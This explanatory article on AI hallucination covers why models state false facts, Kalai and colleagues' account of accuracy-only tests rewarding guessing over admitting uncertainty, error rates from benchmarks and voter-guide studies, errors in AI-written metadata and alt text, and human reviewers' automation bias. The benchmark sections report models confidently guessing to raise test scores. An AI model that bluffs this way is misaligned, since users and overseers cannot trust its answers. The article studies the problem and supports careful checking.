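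Thousands of pages about kettles use the same grammar, the same unit and a similar range of sizes, so the model can learn these patterns. It can't infer this particular kettle's exact capacity from them, and the procedure never checks the number against the kettle.

Predicting the next word works very well for "The capital of France is". So many pages complete that sentence with "Paris" that the model will give the word a probability close to 100%. A likely sequence of words is often true, and errors are concentrated in certain kinds of fact.

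### Why rare facts are error-prone

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, is the best-known account of which facts language models get wrong. In its opening example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

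Language models learn some errors from web pages that contain mistakes, but Kalai and colleagues proved that a pretrained model would produce errors even if every sentence in its training text were true.

Their proof compares writing with a task that is in a sense easier, labelling statements as valid or invalid. Any language model can do the labelling: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. The researchers imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors, and they show that

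error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when labelling − two corrections.

The first correction is small if there are far more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The second is small if the model is well calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text, and pretraining tends to produce such models. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, labelling dates for it as right or wrong is close to guessing, with an error rate near 50%. By the formula, the error rate when writing such birthdays is near 100%.

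OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains factual errors by comparing them to mistakes in sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled examples, software can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the labels were the pets' birthdays, it would keep making errors however advanced it was, because a photograph doesn't show when a pet was born. Models rarely misspell words because spelling is like telling cats from dogs, whereas getting one-off facts right is like guessing the birthdays.

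The researchers also give a rule of thumb for such one-off facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This draws on a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of facts that appear only once is a good estimate of how many others don't appear at all. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears many times. The capacity of a small shop's kettle may appear on a single page, or on none if the product is new. Much of what publishers ask models to write about involves facts like this, including local events, staff biographies and product specifications.

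The 20% rule applies to an idealised case in which the facts are completely random, and both results describe models before the later stages of training. Rarity doesn't explain every error. Models have often invented scholarly references, even though these usually appear in several places online. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

Some errors come from how a model represents text. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Models process text in fragments that can be several letters long, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word first and got the right answer.

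### Why models guess instead of saying "I don't know"

A model that answered "I don't know" about the birthday would not be hallucinating. Developers try to teach models to answer this way after pretraining, and hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

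If a model cannot know someone's birthday, a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none. Over a thousand such questions, a model that always guesses would score about three points on average, while one that always says "I don't know" would score 0. If each wrong answer loses a point instead, the guessing model would average about −995.

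If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of three points and 90% with nine. The researchers want tests to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers.

OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5 Thinking mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, the older model looks slightly better, although it made almost three times as many errors. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

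*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that the researchers added when they published the work in *Nature*. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice and withheld the answer if the two versions disagreed. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this safeguard. When the researchers wrote the scoring rule into the questions, the safeguard improved all four models' scores.

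The experiment is good evidence that ordinary scoring can make a more careful model look worse. It doesn't show how much of a current model's error rate comes from such scoring, since developers also use other tests and train for other goals. Prediction accounts for how a model can produce a false date, but Google's explanation is incomplete without scoring, which helps explain why the model still gives that date so confidently after further training.

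### What web search fixes, and what it leaves

Many AI tools in 2026 retrieve information before they write. The usual method is called grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation. A search program finds relevant pages or files, the software adds passages from them to the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer using those passages.

The model still predicts each fragment, but the retrieved text changes the probabilities. If the prompt includes Alder Kitchen's specification sheet, the probability of "7" after "The kettle holds 1." might rise from 40% to 99%. Google's sentence is still true of the model in a narrow sense, because the search program retrieves the text and the model predicts words that fit it.

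Grounding helps most with facts that were rare or missing in the training text and with facts that have changed since. Google's *Addressing misconceptions and answering questions about GenAI* (2024) describes a model whose football data ends in June 2022. That data doesn't include the winner of that December's World Cup, but the model can answer from a recent news report. Google's research director Anoop Sinha called such techniques helpful but "not foolproof". *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post citing press coverage of OpenAI's figures, reports a hallucination rate of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 and a lower rate with web browsing turned on.

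One remaining cause of error is that **the source may be wrong**. In October 2026, the *Washington Post* asked six popular chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, analysed more than 3,000 of the guides and found frequent errors. For an address in Missouri, ChatGPT listed a US Senate race that was not on the ballot. The errors often came from inaccurate websites that also appeared to have been made with AI. An error that one publisher misses can therefore appear in another company's chatbot, with a link that makes it look well supported.

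**The model may misread a good source.** Alder Kitchen's sheet might list the current 1.7-litre kettle next to last year's 1.5-litre version, and the model could take the capacity from the wrong line. It could also turn "two-year guarantee on the heating element" into a two-year guarantee on the whole kettle. The sheet is correct in both cases, and a reader can't notice the error without opening it.

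**The citation may not support the claim.** A model might write that a kettle is safe for induction hobs and link to a product page that never mentions induction. The claim may be true, but the link wrongly implies that the page confirms it, so anyone who checks the text has to open the page and look for the relevant passage.

Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. A search returns nothing useful, so the model must still guess or decline to answer. This is why they don't expect better search to bring accuracy to 100%.

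An early study of legal research tools is still often cited as evidence that grounding falls short. Researchers at Stanford's RegLab tested products that vendors had marketed for their use of retrieval and found hallucination rates between 17% and 33%, as Rijo reports. The products ran on older models, so the rates are weak evidence about tools sold today, though the types of error are more lasting.

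### Error rates from 2025 and 2026

The table lists results from four sources, each measuring something different. OpenAI published figures for real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on. Forlini (2026) tracked results from OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark for *Fortune* in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software, and its current results are in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The fourth source is a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections, which Gardner (2026) announced for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

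| System and date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, 2025 | Real ChatGPT traffic, with browsing | 12.7% of claims wrong; 22.0% of responses had a major error |
| GPT-5 Thinking, 2025 | Real ChatGPT traffic, with browsing | 4.5% of claims wrong; 4.8% of responses had a major error |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, September 2026 | OpenAI's internal benchmark | 12.2% hallucination rate |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's internal benchmark | 4.2% hallucination rate |
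| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 4% hallucination rate, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
| Seven chatbots, October 2026 | Questions on how to vote | 13.9% of answers wrong or outdated |

The two ChatGPT rows are the closest to ordinary use, and they show a large improvement between models. Both models could browse the web and still made errors, so grounding does not prevent all of them.

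The figures for OpenAI's internal benchmark are uncertain. Forlini compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement and found that the reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day. OpenAI said that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the version of the model and the test settings. Noise of that size is nearly as large as the 4.2% rate itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told *Fortune* that OpenAI had published barely any details of the test and hadn't given the number of questions.

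Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate, which was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, as wrong answers divided by all answers that weren't fully correct, including refusals. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and the other ten wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never declined to answer. A model that gets 20 right and 8 wrong and declines 72 has a rate of 10%. The rate measures how a model behaves when it lacks the right answer, so a publisher who wants to know how many answers are wrong also needs the accuracy figure. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on this test, at 68%.

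Artificial Analysis combines the two in a net score from −100 to 100, which subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. Kalai and colleagues recommend this kind of scoring. When Artificial Analysis (2025) first published results in November 2025, the best models scored just above zero, so they were right barely more often than wrong. By autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54. The true improvement is probably larger, because the firm had since removed questions that had become too easy.

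### The test of chatbots on voting

The voting test is the most useful of these for judging answers about practical details that change. Researchers at Dewey Digital, part of the consultancy Dewey Square Group, took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. They put the questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, for 63 close races. The full project had collected 151,872 answers by late October, but the error rates come from a smaller October sample.

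In that sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics stated an outdated or inaccurate fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Claude was wrong or outdated in one in three answers to voting questions, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports a case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

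In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR, along with NPR's own test of five chatbots. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, while Microsoft and Meta gave general statements. Claude did poorly, but Anthropic's models were near the top of the AA-Omniscience ranking at about the same time, so a rate from one test may not hold for another.

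A month earlier, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026), published in *Time*, described a study with a much higher figure, in which nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. An answer can be incomplete without containing a false statement, so a test that counts omissions will usually find more faults. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that chatbots became twice as accurate in a month.

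Measured error rates do not always fall over time. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that ten leading chatbots returned false claims in response to 35% of its news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites those figures. Models were improving on other tests during the same period.

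### Why no single rate fits all published AI text

None of these researchers checked a random sample of AI-written web pages. They tested answers to questions, and test designers often choose questions because models find them difficult. Most publishers use models for other tasks. If Alder Kitchen supplies full specifications and asks for two sentences, the model has little to invent. If the shop asks for a history of the electric kettle with dates and names, and the model has no search tool, the error rate could be many times higher. Both texts would count as AI-generated under Google's advice.

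Longer texts are also more likely to contain an error. If 4.5% of claims are wrong, as with GPT-5 Thinking on ChatGPT traffic, and errors occur independently, a product description with five claims would have a 21% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.955⁵), and an article with forty claims would have an 84% chance. In practice, errors probably cluster, because a model that has confused two products will get several facts wrong at once, and that would lower both figures. Even so, a low error rate per claim can leave a large share of long articles with at least one mistake.

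The tests also don't account for what publishers do with a model's drafts. Some correct or discard drafts, while others post thousands of them unread, so two sites using the same model and prompts could have very different error rates. Alder Kitchen would learn more by checking its own descriptions against its specification sheets and counting the errors than from any of the published rates.

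## What can go wrong in AI-written titles, descriptions, structured data and alt text?

Errors in metadata are easy to miss because most metadata doesn't appear on the page. An employee of Alder Kitchen could proofread the whole kettle page without seeing its meta description, structured data or alt text. Shoppers still come across them in search results or through a screen reader, and Google's October advice is to check all of them by hand.

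Suppose that a model wrote the kettle's metadata and made one mistake in each element, while the visible text of the page is correct.

| Element | What the model wrote | What is true | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title element | 1.5-litre steel kettle | It holds 1.7 litres | The specification sheet |
| Meta description | Steel kettle for gas and induction hobs, with a five-year guarantee | The guarantee lasts two years | The guarantee terms |
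| Structured data | Price £42, rating 4.9 stars | Customers' ratings average 4.6 | The reviews on the page |
| Alt text | Whistling brushed-steel kettle with a black handle on a gas hob | The kettle has no whistle | The photograph |

All four mistakes are plausible guesses. Many kettles made for the hob do whistle, for example.

### Titles

The title element appears in the browser tab and usually supplies a search result's headline, which Google calls the title link. According to Google's *Influencing your title links in search results*, people often choose a result mainly by its headline. Google's software composes the headline from nine sources, including the title element, the page's main heading, other prominent text and the wording of links to the page. Google (2021) said that September that it used the title element about 87% of the time, up from about 80% before a recent adjustment.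 The share may have changed since.

Google may replace a title element that is half-empty, outdated, in a different language from the page or a poor match for its content. Google gives the example of a university page with the title element "2020 admissions criteria" but a visible heading for 2021. Google may notice the mismatch and show 2021 in the results.

The same process could correct the kettle's title if the page's main heading says "1.7-litre steel kettle". But Google doesn't promise to catch every mismatch, and there would be no mismatch if the heading said only "Steel kettle", or if the model had also written the heading and repeated the wrong capacity there.

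A model can also leave out the detail that distinguishes one product from another. If Alder Kitchen sells the kettle in two sizes and both pages are titled "Steel kettle", shoppers can't tell them apart in the search results. Whoever checks the titles therefore needs to compare them with the titles of similar products as well as with the specification sheets.

Some titles are correct at first and become false later. Google says it will probably leave prices out of the title links for flights, because fares can change every few minutes. A kettle's price changes less often, but a title that includes it will need another check after every sale.

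Google doesn't edit title links by hand for individual sites, so after Alder Kitchen corrects the capacity, shoppers may still see "1.5-litre" in the results until Google crawls and processes the page again. That can take from a few days to a few weeks.

### Descriptions

Google takes most snippets from the text of the page, picking passages that relate to the search. Google's *Control your snippets in search results* says Google sometimes uses the meta description instead, if that might describe the page more accurately, but doesn't explain how its software judges accuracy.

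A false description can be hard for its publisher to find because snippets vary with the search. Someone who searches for "steel kettle guarantee" might see the five-year claim, while an employee who searches for "Alder Kitchen kettle" sees a correct sentence from the page. Checking the description against the guarantee terms in the page's code, or in the shop's page-editing software, is safer than searching for it.

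Google compares a good description to a pitch and suggests using it to bring together details scattered across a page, such as the price and the manufacturer. A model can get these details wrong or drop a qualification to save space, so that "works on induction hobs with a ring of at least 12 cm" becomes "works on induction hobs". Every word of the shorter version comes from the page, but it could mislead someone with a hob that has only smaller rings.

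Google accepts that large database-driven sites may be unable to write descriptions by hand, and it encourages them to generate descriptions with a program. This need not conflict with the October advice, because a simple template that inserts each product's capacity, price and guarantee from the shop's database isn't generative AI. The template can't invent a five-year guarantee, but it will copy any mistake in the database onto the page. For a shop with thousands of products, a template is safer for facts, and a model is more useful for the wording around them.

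### Structured data: valid markup can be false

Google's *General structured data guidelines* set technical and quality rules for structured data, which publishers often call markup. The technical rules cover matters such as the file format and whether Googlebot can reach the page. Google's Rich Results Test, an online validator, finds most breaches of them. The quality rules require markup to be up to date, give a true picture of the page and describe only what readers can see there. Google warns that automated tools can't easily test whether markup meets the quality rules.

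A validator would have reported a missing closing bracket or product name, but it accepts the 4.9 rating because the rating is a number in the right field and within a five-star scale. Anyone who compares the rating with the reviews on the page will find the error.

Comparing the markup with the page won't reveal an error that appears in both. If the model had also written the visible specifications, and given the capacity as 1.5 litres in both places, the two would match but be wrong. Someone would have to check the specification sheet or the kettle itself to find the error.

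Publishers also have a reason to fill in as many fields as they can, because Google tells them that the more recommended properties they provide, the better the result is for users. A model asked for complete markup may invent values for fields that the page doesn't cover. In *LLM4Schema.org*, Dang, Pham and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a recipe for apple pie and told it to keep to the text, but it added a nutrition section with a serving size of one slice. The recipe contained no nutrition information or serving size.

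Dang and colleagues ran one of the few studies to test schema.org markup itself. They checked whether the markup was valid, whether the page's text supported each statement, and whether each value was of the kind specified in the schema.org documentation. Between 40% and 50% of the markup from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed at least one check. However, after the researchers removed the errors from both the AI-written markup and the existing human markup, GPT-4's was better. The journal accepted the paper in 2025, but the models are much older, so the error rate is weak evidence about current tools.

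Newer models rarely get the format wrong, but the values they fill in are less reliable. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a set of labelled fields to fill in from the text. On 5,000 such tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed the required format 99.97% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values exactly matched the reference answers. The best model, GLM-4.7, reached 83.0%.

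The scoring was so strict that a model got no credit for writing "United States" where the reference answer was "American", or for listing the right values in the wrong order. The share of false values was therefore probably well below 17%. But some mismatches were real errors. In a separate set of tasks based on meeting transcripts, the participants discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, and one model recorded the target age as 25 to 35. Singh and colleagues also had the provider's software enforce the format for three models. This changed the share of matching values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points, so it did little to make the content correct.

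Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026), in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, found a similar gap on real web pages. They used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to extract data from pages into predefined fields, and discarded any output that didn't fit the format. Three of the researchers then checked 100 of the remaining examples against the pages and changed 272 of 858 values (31.7%), although a validator would have passed every example. A stronger model working from a short product page should do better, because the researchers deliberately included complex sets of fields and pages that had been cut short.

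Neither of the 2026 studies tested schema.org markup, but their task was close to Alder Kitchen's use of a model to turn a finished page into markup. Both studies support the conclusion that passing a validator is poor evidence that the values are true.

### What a penalty for false markup removes

If a Google reviewer finds misleading markup, the resulting manual action makes the page ineligible for rich results but doesn't lower its ranking. The kettle page would keep its position but lose the stars under its headline, so it could still get fewer visitors. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google added this explanation to its guidelines after a discussion in November 2022, in which Google employee Danny Sullivan pointed out that separate action under the spam policies might affect rankings.

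Google can also decline to show a rich result without taking manual action. It lists fake reviews as an example of misleading markup and warns that ratings from anyone other than actual users may lead to a manual action. A Google reviewer seems unlikely to pursue one kettle rated 0.3 stars too high, but invented ratings on 2,000 products would be far more serious, even if the shop never meant to deceive anyone.

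False markup can also reach people outside Google's results. In *Schema, LLMs and the Low Bar for “Evidence” in GEO*, the blogger markwilliamscook describes putting a fake company address in deliberately invalid markup on a page about ducks and leaving it out of the visible text. (GEO, or generative engine optimisation, means trying to appear in AI answers.) Several chatbots gave the address when he asked where the company was based. He objected when others took this as proof that chatbots process structured data as schema.org intended. The chatbots may simply have read the code as text, which would still give users the wrong address.

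### Alt text

Google calls alt text the most important attribute for describing an image to its search engine. It uses alt text, computer vision and the text of the page to work out what the image shows. It prefers a specific description such as "Dalmatian puppy playing fetch" to "puppy", and warns that a long string of keywords may make a site look like spam.

False alt text is most likely to mislead people who can't see the image. Suppose a blind shopper wants a whistling kettle because the sound signals that the water is boiling. The alt text says that Alder Kitchen's kettle whistles, and nothing else on the page mentions a whistle. A sighted shopper might see in the photograph that the spout has no whistle, but the blind shopper may find out only after buying the kettle.

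AI agents that shop for people could make the same mistake. Google says some of them read a page's accessibility tree, the version of the page that a browser prepares for screen readers and similar software. The tree normally includes alt text.

Alt text describes a particular picture, so whoever checks it needs to open the image as well as the product's specification sheet. If the alt text says the kettle is "on a gas hob" and the shop replaces the photograph with one of the kettle on a table, the alt text becomes false although the kettle hasn't changed. The checker should also read the text around the image. If that text already gives the product's name and the model has just copied the name into the alt text, a screen reader will speak the same words twice.

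Leonardi, Manca and Paternò (2026) point out in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Alt-Text Evaluation in E-Commerce* that accessibility checkers can detect missing alt text but have difficulty determining whether existing alt text fits the image. Standard validators would therefore probably miss all four mistakes on the kettle page.

AI can still improve on the alt text shops have now. Leonardi and colleagues took 157 images from Amazon, eBay, Etsy, Decathlon and Nike and had GPT-4o write new alt text from each image and the text around it. Sixteen students rated the old and new versions on a five-point scale, making 494 comparisons. They rated the AI version higher in 44.5% of them, the same in 36.6% and lower in 18.8%. The students knew which version came from the model. They also judged general quality, so the results don't measure how many descriptions contained errors.

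*It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy more directly by testing four models on 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model correctly identified 98% of the products in photographs without quality problems, and 75% in photographs that were blurred, rotated or badly framed. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 69% when photographs had several of these problems. Rounded labels, such as those on cans, and panels of small text also caused errors.

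A shop's own photographs are usually sharp and well framed, so the 98% is the more relevant figure for Alder Kitchen. Even at that rate, a shop with 2,000 product photographs would have about 40 wrong descriptions. Newer models may do better, but the test mainly covered identifying products, and a caption can name the right kettle but wrongly say it has a whistle.

Shops can't rely on blind customers to report such mistakes. Garg and colleagues cite earlier research in which blind and low-vision people used a prototype app to identify common foods and noticed only about half of its errors. The errors may have been harder to detect because packages were similar in shape and size.

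Diagrams may need more care than photographs. In *Human vs LLM-Generated Alt Text for STEM Image Accessibility*, Cardia, Angileri and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human descriptions of scientific and technical images and found that the AI text was often fluent but left out essential structural details. Similarly, AI alt text for a drawing of the kettle's dimensions could omit the measurements, which would make it of little use.

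The American Foundation for the Blind accepts AI suggestions for alt text but doesn't want AI to be the final author. This is consistent with the findings on online shops, where the model's version was often better than the existing text but sometimes worse.

### Labelling rules for shops

Shops that list products through Merchant Center must also label AI-generated content there. Google introduced the rule for images in February 2024 and extended it to text on 9 April, according to its *2024 Merchant Center product data specification update* (2024).

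Google's *AI-generated content* requires shops to submit AI-written titles and descriptions in fields called "structured title" and "structured description". Each field has one part for the text and another for its source, which the shop must set to "trained_algorithmic_media". These fields are part of the product data that a shop sends to Google and are separate from the structured data on its web pages.

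AI-generated images must carry a similar tag from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. AI tools may embed the tag in the image file, and Google tells shops not to remove it. Some programs that shrink images for the web also delete embedded information, so a shop can easily remove the tag by accident. If Alder Kitchen places a real photograph of its kettle in an AI-generated kitchen, another IPTC tag, "CompositeSynthetic", applies.

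Google's *Title [title] and structured title [structured_title]* warns that Google will disapprove a product whose title doesn't meet the requirements, and the product then won't appear. The title must also describe the product on the linked page. The AI label shows only where the text came from, so Alder Kitchen could submit "1.5-litre steel kettle" with the correct label and the capacity would still be wrong.

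## Does checking by people catch the errors, and could software do it?

In recent experiments, people checking AI-generated text missed from about a fifth to more than two-thirds of its errors, depending on the kind of error and on what they had to check the text against. Software now outperforms a typical untrained checker on some tests, but it does much worse when it fails to find the right evidence, and it can't look up facts that aren't online. The best results so far come from dividing the work between people and software.

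### How to check a text

Google gives no method for checking AI text by hand, but professional fact-checkers publish theirs. Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, turned the guidelines of the news agency AFP into instructions for software. The instructions cover how to split up a claim, how to assess a source and how to tell whether two sources are really independent. (Two shops that copied their figures from the same leaflet count as one source.)

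A publisher can apply the same principles to its own pages. Suppose a model wrote this sentence for Alder Kitchen: "Launched in 2019, our steel kettle holds 1.7 litres, works on every hob and has a five-year guarantee."

1. **List the factual claims.** This sentence makes four, and a person who reads only for style could easily pass over all of them.
2. **Trace each claim to a source other than the model.** The checker has to open the source and find the passage. Asking the same chatbot whether it was right doesn't count, and neither does a link from the chatbot that nobody has opened.
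3. **Correct the claim, or cut it if no source confirms it.**
4. **Record the source and the name of the person who approved the text.**

| Claim | Source | What the checker finds | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched in 2019 | None in the shop's records | No evidence either way | Cut |
| Holds 1.7 litres | Specification sheet | 1.7 litres | Keep |
| Works on every hob | Specification sheet | Gas and induction only | Correct |
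| Five-year guarantee | Guarantee terms | Two years | Correct |

The launch year may well be right, but the shop loses little by leaving it out. If the guarantee changes later, the shop can use the record to find every page that relied on the old terms. The record also makes a second check quicker. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators who checked claims in AI answers saved the web address and passage behind each judgement. Two more people then rechecked 50 of the claims from those passages, and all three verdicts agreed on 94% of them.

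### Three failures in publishing

In January 2023 the technology site CNET corrected 41 of 77 finance articles that it had produced with an AI tool. One stated that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year, when it would earn $300. CNET said its editors had reviewed the articles before publication, but they evidently had not traced or recalculated every figure.

The *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a summer reading list in May 2025 with 15 titles, ten of which did not exist. The supposed authors were real, which made the list look plausible. A freelancer had used AI to write it for a syndication company and admitted that he hadn't checked the result. Looking up the titles would have taken minutes, but the newsroom didn't review the list, and nobody at the paper had to approve it before it went out.

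Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effects on truth, came out in May 2026 with invented quotations. The *New York Times* found more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the sections it reviewed, according to its report, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* (2026). Rosenbaum had disclosed that he used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. He called the errors accidental and took full responsibility.

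One of the quotations was real but had the wrong source. The book credited it to Meredith Broussard's *Artificial Unintelligence*, but she had said it in a 2023 radio interview. A web search for the words might have seemed to confirm the quotation, but a checker who looked in her book would not have found it. Two other quotations were attributed to a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who said they did not appear in it and were also wrong. Here too, the missing step was to open the cited book.

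### Why reviewers miss errors

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on automated output **automation bias**. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people accept something false from an AI, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the AI didn't flag it. An editor at Alder Kitchen would commit the first kind by approving the five-year guarantee, and the second by assuming the rest of the page was correct after a checking tool flagged the guarantee.

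According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts is a strong predictor of this bias, and fluent writing probably makes the bias worse. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), researchers recorded the brain activity of 27 people reading AI-generated text. Their brains responded differently to false and true words only when they recognised the error. The researchers concluded that a fluent, plausible falsehood can weaken the brain's usual reaction to a conflict, so a reader may feel no doubt.

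*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments on reviewing AI suggestions. The researchers showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors. Participants corrected 82% of the errors that involved wrong digits, such as two swapped numerals, and about 77% of those where the figure was in the table but belonged to a different year or category. They corrected only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

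A reviewer at Alder Kitchen might likewise notice "17 litres" but miss a claim that breaks the rules on what a guarantee covers. Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. People who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made fewer corrections, which suggests publishers should make reporting an error as easy as approving a page.

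How well reviewers catch errors also depends on what they see next to the text. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge AI answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation written by a second AI.

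| What people saw | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | About 74% | About 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | About 81% | About 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | About 40% | About 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published acceptance and accuracy rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 86% in every group, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the groups differed widely in how often they accepted wrong answers, which matters most to a publisher. People with the AI explanation rarely rejected a correct answer, but they accepted more than half of the wrong ones. They were just as confident as people in the other groups.

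The experiment was a somewhat unfair test of AI explanations, because the researchers had told the second AI to justify the answer. A tool that looked for faults might do better. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that studies of explanations have conflicting findings, and that in some studies explanations helped people use AI more efficiently. In *CANDY* (2025), a study of misinformation in Chinese, AI help made people more accurate at every level of education from primary school to a master's degree. Each group had only 12 people, but the finding fits the pattern that advice helps when it is usually right.

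A language model's errors can mislead experts too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions first alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a doctor had the right answer and the model gave a wrong one, the doctor kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time.

Some evidence also suggests that automation bias is weaker in real jobs than in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas many of the nine tested online workers who had no stake in the result. An editor whose name is on the page may therefore do better than Beck and Irons's participants. But the doctors had relevant expertise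 and still abandoned some correct answers.

Expertise alone does not make checking reliable either. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI research reports in their own fields. The researchers had hidden test claims among the others, most of them real sentences to which they had added an error. Working without help, the specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. These were technical claims that can take hours to verify, so the figure is a poor guide to how well people check claims about everyday topics such as kettles. But it suggests that a publisher who asks an expert for a quick look at a long AI-written report may still miss errors.

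### What a full check costs

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 AI-written articles contain an error and reviewers catch 70% of these errors. They correct 35 articles, and the other 15 are published with an error, so the share of articles with an error falls from 5% to 1.5%. If the reviewers caught only 40%, like the people who relied on an AI explanation, 30 articles would be published with an error.

A second reviewer who caught 70% of the remaining errors would reduce the 15 to four or five. This optimistically assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely than average to miss the errors the first one missed. In Beck's experiment, most participants overlooked the errors that took knowledge of the rules to spot, and a second person with the same training would often have overlooked them too.

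The main problem with checking metadata by hand is the number of items. A shop with 50,000 pages and four fields on each has 200,000 fields. At 20 seconds a field, checking them takes about 1,111 hours, or roughly 32 weeks for one person working 35 hours a week. At an illustrative wage of £15 an hour, the work costs about £16,700, or 33p a page. Alder Kitchen's 2,000 products would take about 44 hours.

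Twenty seconds is enough to compare a capacity with an open specification sheet, but probably not if the checker has to find the source first. Irons's participants took 33 seconds per answer even with the relevant paragraphs in front of them. At that speed, the large shop would need about 1,833 hours.

Articles take longer, because the facts come from many places. In an experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people who searched the web to check AI-written sentences checked about 25 an hour. At that rate, an article with forty factual sentences would take more than an hour and a half, and 1,000 such articles would take about 1,600 hours.

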